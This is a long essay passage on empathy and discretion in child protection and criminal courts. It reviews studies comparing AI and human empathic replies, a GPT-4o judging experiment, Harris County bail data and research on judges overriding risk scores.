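Experiments have produced evidence against the claim about words. In *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* (2025), Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht report four experiments with 556 participants in all. They wrote ten short accounts of good and bad experiences and collected replies to each from people and from ChatGPT, then running a version of GPT-4. Participants read a human reply and an AI reply to the same account, rated both for compassion on a five-point scale, and picked the better one.

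In the first experiment, the human replies came from the five writers, out of ten, whom the research team judged most compassionate. The 54 participants, who did not know who had written each reply, rated the AI replies 4.08 on average and the human replies 3.50. In the third experiment, five trained volunteers from a Toronto crisis line replaced those writers. The gap hardly changed, with 247 participants rating the AI replies 4.08 and the volunteers' replies 3.47. Telling participants who had written each reply cut the AI's lead from 0.83 points to 0.38, but they still preferred the AI reply 62 percent of the time.

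The comparison was not quite fair to the volunteers, who were trained to help callers by telephone but here had to write to somebody who did not exist. The participants were also judging comfort meant for someone else. And because the researchers had made up the accounts, no real person could confirm whether ChatGPT had understood them correctly. The experiments are therefore good evidence about the wording of the replies, but much weaker evidence about whether ChatGPT understands people.

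In *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses*, Gueorguieva, Zhan and colleagues suggest that language models succeed at expressing empathy because they have learned a template that people like, made up of moves such as validating someone's feelings and paraphrasing what they said. Even a template could have improved some of the visits that Lynch, Newlands and Forrester studied. In one, a mother mentioned her own mother's death, and her social worker did not acknowledge her grief, as a model following the template probably would have.

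Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026) came closer to real conditions in *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*. In the last of their four studies, 148 people described six situations from their own lives and chose whether a human or an AI would reply to each. Most later received up to two replies, each correctly labelled and from the source they had chosen. They rated the AI replies about a quarter of a point higher on a seven-point scale, both for empathy and for making them feel heard.

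The size of the AI's lead depends heavily on which human replies it is compared with. It led by more than 0.8 points against replies by undergraduate research assistants, but by only about 0.2 against the best replies from the earlier Toronto research. In all four studies, people still chose the human more often, 57 to 62 percent of the time. They rated only replies from the source they had chosen, so some of the AI's lead may reflect the kinds of problems people prefer to take to an AI.

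All these comparisons are with strangers. A family that has known the same social worker for two years might well give different ratings, though many families never keep one that long.

### The same words under a different name

Knowing that a machine wrote a reply changes how people receive it. *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports nine studies in which a total of 6,282 participants described their own emotional situations. An AI wrote all the replies, but the researchers told some participants that a person had written theirs. Participants rated the supposedly human replies as more empathic and supportive, and felt better after reading them. Their ratings fell if they suspected that the "human" had used AI to help.

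The penalty varied with the kind of empathy. In one part of the research, the team prompted the AI to stress understanding, shared feeling or concern. Harvard Business School AI Institute's *It Feels Like AI Understands, But Do We Care?*, a summary published by one researcher's own institute, reports that the label made almost no difference to replies that showed understanding. Replies that expressed shared feeling or concern seemed more empathic when participants thought a person had written them. Ordinary people apparently draw much the same distinction as philosophers, accepting that a machine has understood them but not that it cares.

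The researchers also let participants choose between getting an AI reply immediately and waiting for a human one. Many chose to wait, and some did so even when a person would only read about their experience and not reply.

These findings are compatible with the Toronto ones. People respond better to the wording of AI replies but worse to the AI label, and the net effect varies from study to study. *AI-Generated Empathy*, a review of the research, describes both effects. In an earlier experiment by Yin, Jia and Wakslak, which Ovsyannikova and colleagues recount, the effects cancelled out, and people felt equally heard by humans and AI when the replies were accurately labelled.

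Results are of little use to a child-protection agency unless participants were correctly told whether they were dealing with a person or an AI. Leanne would be entitled to know whether she was talking to a person, and an agency that hid this would be deceiving someone over whom it has a great deal of power.

### Whether the feeling has to be real

Some philosophers and psychologists think empathy requires more than a well-worded reply. Montemayor, Halpern and Fairweather (2021), in *In principle obstacles for empathic AI*, argue that even better engineering could not make AI a replacement for human empathy in health care. *What Is Required for Empathic AI?* (2024) sets out the reasoning they share with several other scholars, which is that patients must sense that a carer wants to help because the patient's wellbeing matters in itself. On the more demanding version, patients must also sense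 that the carer has real and appropriate feelings about their suffering, and correctly naming those feelings would not be enough.

Anat Perry, a psychologist at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, has developed a version of this case based on the effort that empathy takes. *Considering the Role of Human Empathy in AI-Driven Therapy* (Rubin, Arnon and colleagues, 2024), which she co-wrote, accepts that AI will probably recognise emotions well. It says that AI does not share them or care about anyone, "at least in its current form", which is more cautious than Snow's "never". The paper argues that people have limited time and emotional energy, so when someone gives these to you, it shows that you matter to them. A chatbot gives up nothing to offer sympathy, and its sympathy is available to everybody. *The Predictive Value of Empathy or Why We Devalue Empathy From AI* (Perry, 2026) adds that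 people value empathy because it helps them predict how the other person will treat them in future.

The prediction argument applies only partly to social work. Social workers are paid to visit families they did not choose, and the one who listens most kindly to Leanne may still ask a court to remove Ben. But a worker who cares about the family may also make an extra phone call to find Leanne a night-time childminder, so Leanne has good reason to want to know whether the worker's warmth is real. She can't use a chatbot's warmth to predict what the agency will do next.

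Wenger and colleagues asked participants how much effort had gone into each reply. The more effort people perceived, the more empathic they found the reply, as Perry would expect, but they credited the AI with more effort than the humans. People may not consider that a machine wrote a long, attentive message in a few seconds.

In *In praise of empathic AI*, Inzlicht, Cameron and colleagues examine how a machine's expressions of empathy affect the people who receive them, and set aside whether it can have empathy. They say it could be a real gain in welfare if more people ended up feeling understood and cared for. Paul Bloom, a member of the group, has a further reason to be interested because he objects to human empathy. The group tested ChatGPT with prompts modelled on classic psychology experiments. They found that it kept expressing empathy for strangers and did not favour one ethnic or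 religious group. It also refused to move someone it had expressed sympathy for ahead of others, unlike Batson's participants, who did this for Sheri Summers. The researchers' trials were informal, so they prove little about how a deployed system would behave.

They also warn that a chatbot that supports people unconditionally may encourage harmful behaviour, and that a company could use its product's apparent sympathy to manipulate users. The first danger is serious in child protection, where a parent who says that the baby cries on purpose needs something other than validation.

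*Empathy in AI for Health and Care Settings* defends AI more modestly. It argues that health care usually defines empathy as understanding a patient's feelings and communicating that understanding, so anyone who rules AI out because it cannot feel holds it to a stricter standard than doctors face. The same could be said of social work research, where Lynch and her colleagues scored only the worker's words.

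Inzlicht's group has the stronger argument about effects so far, because people do feel heard by machines. The group also cites research in which people disclosed more to virtual agents because they were less worried about being judged. This could help with fact-finding, but Leanne has more than embarrassment to fear and might say less to software that stores every word.

Who responds matters too, apart from the effects of the response. The participants who waited just so that a person would read their story wanted somebody to know what had happened to them, and a better-written reply from a machine would not have given them that. This is a sound reason to keep human workers in contact with families.

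### Sympathy and precedent in a war crimes appeal

Judging offers a different test, because a judge's sympathy can change who wins. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o an experiment designed by Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn, in which 31 US federal judges had taken part. Participants decided a simulated appeal based on a real case from the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. The case papers portrayed the defendant either sympathetically or unsympathetically, and the lower court's decision either followed precedent or went against it. Comparing the four combinations shows how strongly each factor affects the outcome.

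Sympathy influenced the judges, and precedent affected them less. GPT-4o followed precedent closely and ignored how the case papers portrayed the defendant. Law students who had taken the same test behaved much like the model. Posner and Saran then tried to make GPT-4o act more like a judge, for instance by asking it to predict how a panel of judges would rule or by telling it to consider sympathy. It mentioned the sympathetic facts but dismissed them as legally irrelevant.

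*The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (Posner and Saran, 2025), a blog post about the experiment, suggests that experienced judges depart from strict rules because good judging requires it, and that AI may be unable to replicate this "distinctly human form of judgment". Anthropic's language model Claude drafted the post, and Posner and Saran lightly edited it.

The experiment cannot support so strong a conclusion. The appeal had no agreed right answer, so the judges' sympathy may have been wisdom or bias. The University of Chicago Law School's *AI Research From Eric Posner, Shivam Saran Featured in Washington Post* reproduces a newspaper column that makes the same point and adds that wisdom and bias may be the same thing. The sample was also small, with 31 judges split across four versions, or about eight for each. A judge who is more lenient because the papers portray a defendant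 sympathetically is also rather like Batson's participants, who moved Sheri up the list.

The post also attributes the model's formalism to its "architecture", but a few failed prompts are weak evidence for that. Developers use further training to shape how a model weighs such considerations, and they have released several generations of models since GPT-4o. Newer models might respond to sympathy more or less than GPT-4o did. Still, the result suggests that a court using GPT-4o alongside a risk score would have gained careful legal analysis but not the kind of counterweight Snow has in mind.

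### What machines can read and what someone has to go and see

Snow writes that many predictive tools process case notes as well as numbers, but she found a common belief among the practitioners she interviewed that such tools use only numbers. Those who believed this were more reluctant to consider a tool's advice.

Caseworkers' notes contain much that a score built from tick-boxes would miss. Saxena, Moon and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking "Risk" in Algorithmic Systems Through A Computational Narrative Analysis of Casenotes*, analysed notes from a child-welfare agency in the American Midwest. They used a topic model, a program that finds groups of words that tend to occur together, and guided it with words linked to the themes they wanted to study. They found that the child-welfare system itself put families at risk, because caseworkers watched parents too closely and parents had little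 say in decisions. Risks also changed over the course of a case, which a score calculated on one day cannot reflect.

Saxena and colleagues warn against feeding case notes into predictive tools. A note is one worker's account and carries that worker's biases. Suppose two workers see the same bare fridge. One writes "no food in the home", and the other writes "fridge nearly empty, mother gets paid tomorrow". A program that reads only the notes would treat the family differently depending on which one it was given.

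Using notes also makes the human check less independent. If a worker's suspicion goes into the notes and raises the score, the worker may then take the high score as confirmation.

Language models can now do far more than count words. They can read a family's entire file, detect that a note from June contradicts one from March, and describe what is in a photograph of a kitchen. Other software can transcribe a phone call. This weakens Snow's example of Molly and the erratic mother, because part of Molly's advantage was that she was on the call, and a newer tool could have had access to it too. It is unclear whether the tool would have recognised psychosis as reliably as she did.

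A home visit is harder to replace. Someone has to persuade Leanne to open the door, then decide to look in the fridge. Someone has to notice that Ben glances at his mother before he answers, find a reason to talk to him alone, and ask a four-year-old a question he can understand. What the worker sees depends on what she did just before, so a recording can't replace the visit. The agency could ask Leanne to send photographs, but she would choose what to photograph. It could put cameras in the flat, but that would be a severe form of the surveillance that Saxena and colleagues already found excessive.

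So agencies still need people to observe families. If the observer can record what she saw, she doesn't have to make the final decision, and neither does the listener in Coglianese's proposal. The reason to let her override the score is that she may have noticed something she could not put in the record. She may leave the flat uneasy about Ben without being able to say why, and her unease, like Molly's, could come from expertise or bias.

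## Discretion and justice in the individual case

A social worker who feels uneasy about a child after a home visit can act on that unease only if her agency gives her discretion. The usual argument for discretion works only if officials who depart from a risk score do better than the score. A second, moral argument would apply even if the scores predicted perfectly. On this view, people are entitled to a decision based on their own circumstances, and not only on how people with similar records have behaved.

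### Judgment under a standard

Discretion lets an official choose among permitted decisions, but the freedom to choose varies greatly. In *The Model of Rules*, the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin (1967) explained the difference with a sergeant who has to pick men for a patrol. If the lieutenant tells him to take his five most experienced men, he needs judgment because experience is hard to compare, but he has a standard that he may fail to meet. If the lieutenant tells him to take any five he likes, the order gives him no standard, and Dworkin called this discretion in a strong sense. Other people could still call the sergeant's choice stupid or spiteful, but they could not say he had disobeyed.

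People also say an official has discretion when nobody can overturn the official's decision. Dworkin kept this meaning separate because a final decision can still be wrong.

Officials who use risk scores seldom have discretion in the strong sense. When neither of Allegheny's defaults applies, a supervisor uses her own judgment, but she must still decide whether the report warrants an investigation. She can't reject a report because she went to school with the father. People who defend discretion as a counterweight to scores mostly want officials to have room to use judgment under a standard. That judgment can be wrong, so it makes sense for someone to check it.

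Lawyers distinguish rules, which attach a fixed result to easily established facts, from standards. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (Manchanda, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives examples of both from Harris County, Texas, which includes Houston. The county used to set bail for minor offences from a written schedule, which started at $500 and rose in steps of $500 with the charge and the person's record. Magistrates nearly always followed it, in hearings that lasted a minute or two. The schedule was consistent, but it kept people in jail because they were too poor to pay.

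A court settlement replaced it in 2019. Most people arrested for minor offences now go home promptly under a rule that involves no discretion. The rest, including those accused of domestic violence or of offending while on pretrial release, go before a magistrate. To set money bail, the magistrate must find "clear and convincing evidence" that they may flee or endanger the public. Because this is a standard, two conscientious magistrates can disagree about whether the evidence meets it.

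### Why front-line work resists rules

Michael Lipsky's *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980) gives the best-known account of why agencies cannot replace frontline workers' judgment with instructions. Some situations are too complicated, and no police officer could carry directions for every encounter that might turn violent. Others call for a response to the people involved, because the public wants compassion and flexibility from officials as well as impartiality. Lipsky's third reason is less flattering to workers: discretion supports their self-regard and encourages clients to believe that the worker holds the key to their well-being.

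Adding rules does not always reduce discretion. The welfare departments Lipsky described had so many regulations, which changed so often, that staff could follow only some of them and had to choose which. Officials also find discretion that nobody meant to give them. American veterans' hospitals once barred their doctors from treating outpatients, except for tests before an expected admission. Doctors used the exception to treat people they did not plan to admit. When the hospitals began to allow outpatient care, the pre-admission list at one of them fell from 122 patients to 73 in five months, and 51 patients moved straight to the new programme.

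Those doctors bent a rule to treat patients in the way they thought was right. Lipsky did not expect discretion to generally work out so well. Staff with huge caseloads have to process people in bulk, and he thought that at worst they give in to favouritism and stereotyping. One of his examples is the prison guard who reports an inmate for "silent insolence", which may mean no more than a dirty look.

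The guard has plenty of discretion and shows no empathy. A benefits clerk who has to refuse a grieving widow's claim because it arrived a day late may feel deeply for the widow but have no power to help. An agency can give its staff discretion or take it away by memo, but it cannot do the same with empathy.

The political theorist Zacka (2018) argues that front-line workers who cannot meet all the demands of their role often narrow their idea of what the job involves, usually without noticing. A social worker who does this keeps all her authority but may have lost much of the sensitivity that was the reason for giving it to her.

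*A Framework of High-Stakes Algorithmic Decision-Making for the Public Sector* (Saxena, Badillo-Urquiola and colleagues, 2021) divides discretion in child welfare into professional expertise, value judgments and mental shortcuts. The moral argument about discretion concerns the value judgments, and hardly anyone would defend discretion for the sake of the shortcuts.

### Equity and mercy

The oldest version of the moral argument comes from Aristotle, in Book 5 of the *Nicomachean Ethics*. Every law is general, he wrote, but some matters have no general statement that is correct. Lawmakers therefore write down what holds in most cases, knowing that it will sometimes be wrong. When the wording fits a case badly, it is right to decide as the lawmaker would have done "if he had known". Aristotle called this correction equity and counted it as a kind of justice, better than strict legal justice.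 He compared it to the lead rule that builders used on Lesbos, which bent to follow the shape of the stone.

A judge who follows Aristotle has to serve the law's purpose, which is a standard in Dworkin's terms, so she is not free to do as she likes.

A cut-off on a risk score is a general statement too. Suppose a family in Allegheny scores 19 largely because of a violent man who used to live in the house and has since died. A supervisor who drops the report does what the designers would have wanted. But the cut-off is meant to find children in danger, so her correction only makes the prediction more accurate. Equity can add something more only where a rule has a purpose besides prediction, as the rules of punishment do.

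*Mercy* (Tasioulas, 2003) distinguishes equity from mercy in criminal punishment. A criminal code made of general rules will sometimes punish people who do not deserve it, punish others too harshly, and let some off too lightly. Equity corrects errors in both directions. Mercy instead starts from the punishment that someone deserves and reduces it out of charity, for instance because the offender is sincerely sorry or had a terrible childhood.

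In *Equity and Mercy*, Martha Nussbaum (1993) thinks a judge who takes in an offender's whole history, much as a reader follows a character in a novel, will usually be more lenient. *Explanation and Condemnation*, a chapter in a collection edited by Pedro Tabensky, traces her view to the Roman philosopher Seneca and summarises it as the claim that people become more merciful when they are sensitive to how adverse circumstances affect human beings. The moral argument most needs empathy here, specifically perspective-taking, because the judge has to understand how the offence looked to the person who committed it. Discretion then allows her to act on that understanding.

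Some philosophers think courts should not show mercy. Tasioulas discusses Ross Harrison's objection that mercy means treating identical cases differently, which a state should not do. Tasioulas answers that mercy has grounds, such as repentance, which recur from case to case, so a court can compare offenders on them and mercy need not be a whim. A second objection is that mercy seems unjust if it gives people less punishment than they deserve. Tasioulas replies that charity is a value in its own right and can compete with justice.

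Douglas Hay argued that in eighteenth-century England, where a vast range of property crimes carried the death penalty, frequent pardons kept the public from revolting against the law and reminded the poor whom they had to thank for mercy. An official who can spare people has power over them, and agencies should remember this when they describe discretion as kindness.

### Two defendants with the same score

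In *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness* (2019), Reuben Binns, an Oxford researcher on algorithmic fairness, applies to algorithms the older idea of individualised justice, the ideal that a person be judged on the particulars of the case and not only as a member of a group. Binns argues that no statistical model can meet this ideal, because however finely a model sorts people, everybody with the same recorded features gets the same result. A person involved in the decision may be able to serve the ideal by considering facts the model leaves out and reasons for leniency it could not take into account.

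Two hypothetical defendants, Denise and Karl, are both 34, and each has taken a neighbour's car without permission. Each has another charge pending, one misdemeanour conviction and one missed court date from last year. The PSA puts both in group 4 of 6 for risk of failing to appear. Karl took a car to sell it, while Denise took one at two in the morning to get away from a partner who was beating her.

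Her lawyer tells the court four things that are not in the record, and each matters for different reasons.

| Fact about Denise | Risk of missing court | Blame | Need |
|---|---|---|---|
| She took the car to escape a beating | Unclear | Much lower | Protection from her partner |
| She missed last year's hearing because he had locked her in | Lower, if she stays away from him | None for the missed hearing | None by itself |
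| She is sleeping on a friend's sofa | Higher, since letters may not reach her | No effect | Somewhere to live |
| He is looking for her | Higher, if she is afraid to be seen at court | No effect | An address kept off public papers |

A judge who hears all this might reasonably conclude that Denise is more likely than Karl to miss her next hearing. She is still much less to blame. Even if the PSA could give her exact probability of returning, the court would know nothing more about what she deserves, so the moral argument does not depend on the score's accuracy.

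A judge should use different facts for different decisions. When setting bail, the judge should consider Denise's risk and her needs, because bail is not a punishment. A text message to her friend's phone might work better than weekly reporting, and an order to live at her old address would be dangerous. The judge should consider her lesser blame at sentencing. Some legal systems' rules already partly account for lesser blame, for example by making duress a defence, but legislators cannot foresee every kind of excuse.

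The argument from blame has much less force in child protection, because nobody is deciding what Leanne deserves. She is not at fault for her mother's death or for losing her childminder with it, but that does not make Ben any safer at night. The particulars of her case matter because they affect how much danger Ben is in and what would help. If a night-time childminder would help, nobody could learn that from a score between 1 and 20.

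### Whether judgment also generalises

Binns takes the term "individualised justice" from the legal philosopher Frederick Schauer, who was sceptical of the ideal. Schauer argued in *Profiles, Probabilities, and Stereotypes* (2003) that all judgment relies on generalisation. If Denise's judge believes her because she has bruises on her arms and a neighbour heard screaming, the judge is assuming that marks like those usually come from being grabbed and that people with nothing to gain usually tell the truth. Deciding that Denise is less to blame also relies on a belief about how fear affects people. Without generalising, the judge could not conclude anything. On this view, judges and scores both put people into groups and differ only in how finely they do it. A model with 100 factors might sort people more finely than a judge with three minutes for each case.

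The objection succeeds against the most ambitious version of the ideal. Binns writes that individual justice requires assessing each case on its own, "disregarding any previous knowledge" inferred from similar cases, but no one can do that.

A more modest version of the argument holds. The PSA's designers chose its nine factors before Denise was arrested, and none of them had planned for a defendant whose partner locked her in. A judge can see why that matters as soon as the lawyer mentions it. The developers could add a tenth factor for such cases, but the next defendant would have some other story. The judge generalises too, but she can consider factors that nobody listed in advance, which the PSA can't do however much its list is refined. Its data also record Denise's missed hearing and Karl's identically. The philosophers Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach make a related point about unjust societies,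 where they think algorithms left to themselves have too crude a model of which cases are relevantly alike.

The judge uses her generalisations to find out what happened to Denise, while the PSA's grouping reflects only what other people did. This difference matters a great deal for blame, because nobody deserves to be punished for other people's conduct. It matters less for risk, because Denise's next hearing has not happened yet and the judge, like the score, can only go by how people in her position tend to behave. So Schauer's objection is strong against the idea that officials make uniquely individual predictions, but weaker against the idea that they can judge what an individual deserves.

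Two writers draw stronger conclusions. Geddes (2022), in *The Death of the Legal Subject*, argues that using predictive algorithms in judging is incompatible with the law's commitment to individualised justice. Binns (2022), in *Human Judgment in algorithmic loops*, argues that only human judgment can meaningfully serve that kind of justice. The open list alone no longer supports a claim this strong, because a current language model can read the lawyer's account of the locked door and explain why it bears on the missed hearing. Defending Binns's conclusion today would probably require a different argument, that a person should answer for the decision.

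### Similar cases and different magistrates

If judges are free to respond to Denise's story, the outcome may depend on which judge she gets. Binns asks how individual justice can fit alongside consistency, and warns that officials may apply their judgment unevenly, so that some people get individual attention while others are judged by their score alone. Karl, for example, may also have a story that the judge never hears because his lawyer didn't ask about it.

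Harris County shows how large the problem can be. Manchanda and colleagues studied 22,361 bail cases heard there by 21 magistrates from 2020 to early 2025, after the settlement had given magistrates real discretion. In 82.5 percent of cases, the magistrate refused a "personal bond", which releases someone on a promise to return, with no money paid in advance.

The researchers fitted decision trees to each magistrate's rulings. A decision tree is a short series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the defendant is over 24 or has a case pending, that ends in a prediction. Many trees can fit the same rulings about equally well, so for each magistrate the team collected all the simple trees that were nearly as accurate as the best one. They then looked for rulings that every one of these trees got wrong. These "unexplainable" cases made up 2 to 33 percent of rulings, depending on the magistrate,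 and about 18 percent overall.

The team set those cases aside and fitted a new tree, with at most five levels of questions, to the rest. For 17 of the 21 magistrates, it reproduced at least 85 percent of the remaining decisions. Removing the awkward cases first makes the trees look more accurate. Before that step, the best tree matched about 60 percent of the least predictable magistrate's rulings and 99 percent of the most predictable magistrate's. Still, for most of these magistrates, a few facts from the file were enough to reproduce most of the decisions they made after hearing from a prosecutor and a public defender.

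The trees differed between magistrates. Age was important for all 21 and the number of earlier warrants for 19. For 12 of them, the 15 most important facts included whether the defendant was African American. This doesn't prove that those magistrates took race into account, because race may stand in for something else, but the county ought to look for an explanation. When the team ran the trees for two of the magistrates on the same cases, the trees gave opposite answers for 94 percent of defendants aged 24 or under, perhaps because one magistrate treated youth as a risk and the other treated it as a reason for leniency.

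To measure consistency, the researchers matched cases that looked alike in the data, giving more weight to important facts such as the offence and the defendant's age. Two similar cases ended the same way about 76 percent of the time when the same magistrate heard both, and about 55 percent of the time when different magistrates heard them. The researchers call the 55 percent figure close to random guessing.

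That description needs qualifying, because two magistrates who ignored the facts and refused bonds at random 82.5 percent of the time would still agree in about 71 percent of cases (0.825² + 0.175²). The 55 percent figure therefore suggests that grants and refusals were much more evenly mixed in the matched cases than in the county's cases as a whole, and it is hard to say exactly how much agreement chance would produce. The gap between 76 and 55 percent is better evidence because both figures come from the same set of matched cases. Two "similar" cases may differ in ways the data don't record, but this should happen about as often when one magistrate hears both as when two magistrates hear one each. Slight differences in the magistrates' mix of cases may explain some of the 21-point gap, but probably not all of it.

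### What the hearing records showed

Manchanda and colleagues read the records of 100 of the unexplainable cases and found a more ordinary explanation than bias or carelessness in every one. Some were clerical errors, such as a form with the boxes ticked for two incompatible kinds of bond. In others, the magistrate knew about charges or custody outside Harris County, which the county's data did not cover. One magistrate noted that a defendant had missed court because he was in custody elsewhere, and released him without payment.

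In the remaining cases the magistrate had heard something about the offence itself. The researchers compare two men who faced the same charge of assaulting a family member, with both offences in the same class under the penal code. One had threatened a woman and slammed a car door on her ankle, and the magistrate granted him a personal bond. The other had punched his wife repeatedly and hit their three-month-old child, and he did not get a personal bond.

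These records are mostly the magistrates' own account of their reasons, and a prejudiced magistrate is unlikely to write the prejudice down. The records also do not show whether the magistrates judged the danger correctly, which depends on what the defendants did next. They do show that when magistrates departed from their usual pattern, the reason was generally a fact about the case. The published examples contain nothing like mercy, which is to be expected at a bail hearing, and the details did not always help the defendant. Nussbaum expects a closer look to make judges more lenient, but it led to harsher treatment for the man who hit the baby, which Aristotle's equity allows.

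Better records would make some of this discretion unnecessary. The county could share data with its neighbours and record how badly a victim was hurt. The man who was in custody elsewhere needed somebody to listen to him only because no database had the dates. But some facts would still come out for the first time at the hearing, however good the data became.

In a minority of cases, the Harris County magistrates used their discretion to respond to something particular about the defendant, and individualised justice is a good reason to let them. In the rest, each magistrate in effect applied a private rule, and the rules differed. This fits Lipsky's argument that the separate decisions of front-line staff add up to policy. A magistrate who is habitually hard on the young treats a 22-year-old defendant as a member of a group, as a score would, but uses unpublished criteria that differ from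 those in the next courtroom. The county could give all its magistrates the same starting point for routine cases and still let them depart from it when they learn something particular about the defendant.

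## What judges and probation officers add when they depart from a score

When Harris County's magistrates broke their usual pattern, they generally had a reason based on the case, but the hearing records could not show whether they had judged the danger correctly. The third premise of the counterweight argument depends on such judgments being correct, at least where "better" means more accurate. Courts are a good place to test this because they record whether released defendants miss a hearing or are arrested again.

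### The broken leg

The American psychologist Paul Meehl gave the standard example of a person rightly overruling a formula. A formula predicts from a professor's habits that he will go to the cinema tonight, but a friend knows that he broke his leg this morning. The friend should ignore the formula because it does not account for broken legs. They would be hard to add, since hardly anyone in the data broke a leg on the day being predicted.

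The example is convincing because the fact is easy to check and leaves almost no doubt about what the professor will do. Courts see similar cases, such as that of the Harris County defendant who missed a hearing because he was in custody elsewhere. But most departures from a score rest on weaker facts. In 1989 Meehl, Robyn Dawes and David Faust warned that experts who are free to overrule a formula tend to find too many exceptions.

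Meehl's work also began a long line of research comparing experts with formulas. In *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction*, William Grove and four colleagues (2000) brought together 136 such studies. The formulas were about 10 percent more accurate on average. Experts often did equally well, but they did substantially better in only 6 to 16 percent of the studies, depending on the analysis. They did worse relative to the formulas when the information included a clinical interview, which counts against the idea that a face-to-face meeting supplies what a score lacks.

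These comparisons tested the expert against the formula. An official with a risk score can accept it in ordinary cases, so she only needs to do better than the formula in the cases where she departs from it.

### What an override has to beat

A simple notation helps to show when she will. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, a review of research on judges and risk tools, write the two predictions like this:

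tool's prediction = f(X)

judge's prediction = g(X, U, ε)

X stands for the recorded facts, such as age, charges and criminal history. U stands for facts about the case that the tool does not have, and the paper's examples are a gang tattoo and expressions of remorse. The last term, ε, is noise, meaning cues that catch the judge's attention but are of little or no use in predicting what the defendant will do. The paper's examples of noise include fatigue and the defendant's demeanour.

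Remorse and demeanour are hard to separate in practice because judges usually infer remorse from demeanour. A tearful apology could belong to U or to ε, and a judge can't tell which from how confident she feels. The functions f and g also differ, since a judge may weigh the recorded facts better or worse than the tool does. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe an experiment in which a rule using only two factors best described the bail decisions of about three quarters of the judges, so these judges may be leaving much of U unused.

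If the judge weighs X about as well as the tool, her overrides improve accuracy only when she gains more from U than she loses to noise. An invented example shows how large that gain must be. A tool gives yes-or-no answers in 100 cases and is right in 70, and an official reverses 20 of its answers.

| How she picks the 20 cases | Errors fixed | Errors created | Right out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
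| At random | 6 | 14 | 62 |
| Well enough to break even | 10 | 10 | 70 |
| Well | 14 | 6 | 78 |

If a tool is right 70 percent of the time, a judge or probation officer who reverses 20 of its answers at random will overturn about 14 correct ones. To correct as many errors as she introduces, she has to find a group of cases in which the tool is wrong half the time, so knowing that it is wrong in 30 percent of cases overall is not enough.

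The more accurate a tool is, the harder it is for officials to improve on it by overriding it. If a tool were right in 90 of 100 cases, an official who reversed 20 of its answers would introduce at least ten new errors, even if they corrected all ten of the tool's. Current tools make more errors than that. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026), in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, put the accuracy of COMPAS at about 65 percent, roughly what people with no expertise in criminal justice achieve. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi think those lay people did well because the experimenters told them immediately whether each guess was right. In studies without such feedback, people predicted considerably less well. Judges seldom get feedback that quickly, and they never get it for the people they detain.

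### The outcomes nobody sees

That gap affects researchers too. If a judge detains Karl when the tool recommended releasing him, nobody finds out whether he would have come back to court. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. If they assume that Karl would have behaved like released defendants with the same record, they may mistake a good override for a bad one. The judge may have detained him because of something in U, such as a threat he made against a witness, which would make him riskier than those defendants.

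A second problem is that decisions depend on more than predicted risk. A judge passing sentence also considers what the offender deserves and whether the sentence will deter others. If she releases somebody who then reoffends, she may have misjudged the risk, or she may have judged it correctly and thought prison would be unjust.

Biased policing causes a third problem. If a judge discounts a defendant's score because the police are quick to arrest people like him, the judge could be right about the defendant's conduct and still be counted as wrong when the police arrest the defendant again. Missed hearings are a safer measure because they depend less on policing.

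The best-known attempt to avoid these problems is *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), by Jon Kleinberg and four colleagues. As Dyevre and Shahvaroughi recount, the team studied bail because the law required judges to consider only the risk that a defendant would flee or be rearrested, which left fewer other aims to confuse the comparison. The court also assigned cases at random to judges who differed in leniency, so the researchers could use outcomes in the lenient judges' cases to estimate what would have happened to people whom stricter judges jailed.

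"Human Decisions and Machine Predictions" found that judges released defendants with a predicted risk of 75 percent almost as often as those with a risk of 48 percent. Stricter judges jailed more people at every level of risk, not just the highest. In simulations, release decisions based on the researchers' algorithm could have cut crime by up to 24.7 percent without jailing more people, or cut jailing by up to 41.9 percent without more crime.

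The team also trained a model to imitate the judges using only recorded facts, and found that following the model's decisions would have reduced crime more than the judges' own decisions did. Such a model reproduces the judges' habits but leaves out whatever is irregular in their decisions, including both noise and anything they learned from U. Since removing both would have improved the results, the noise apparently hurt the judges' decisions more than U helped them.

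Ashesh Rambachan later analyzed the same data more cautiously, with weaker assumptions about what the judges wanted, and estimated that at least 20 percent of them made systematic mistakes about risk. Replacing their decisions with an algorithm's where those mistakes occurred was an improvement, but whether replacing every decision would help depended on how one valued the different errors.

### Sixty-two judges and one tool

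Kleinberg's judges were not responding to his algorithm, so the study provides little evidence about overrides. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) examined judges who saw risk scores in a working paper, *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*. In a large city in the mid-Atlantic United States, the court gave bail judges two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of missing court and one for the risk of a new arrest, and a recommendation to release or detain. The data covered 37,855 cases and 62 judges between October 2016 and March 2020.

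The judges rejected 12 percent of the recommendations to release and 54 percent of the recommendations to detain. Some of these overrides don't reflect a judge's skill, because a judge who is stricter than the tool's designers will detain more people even if she agrees with the tool about who is riskiest. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the tool at the judge's own release rate. For a judge who released 80 percent of defendants, they asked how much misconduct (missed hearings or new arrests) there would have been if she had released the 80 percent with the lowest scores.

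Some of those low-scoring defendants had been in jail, so the researchers had to estimate how they would have behaved if released. The court assigned judges to cases almost at random within a shift, so every judge saw much the same mix of people. Some judges released nearly everybody whose score was below a given cut-off, and the misconduct rate among those defendants is close to what it would be if the whole group were free. The researchers plotted each judge's release and misconduct rates for the group, drew a line through the points, and extended it to a release rate of 100 percent. They repeated this for a range of cut-offs.

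Angelova, Dobbie and Yang estimate that 90 percent of the judges did worse than the tool when they overrode it and 10 percent did better. They report the same shares in their working paper and in the version published in the *Review of Economic Studies* in 2025. In the working paper, they also estimate that the judges' discretion raised misconduct among released defendants by 2.4 percentage points on average, or about 15 percent, and that 69 percent of the judges would have done better by releasing the same number of people at random.

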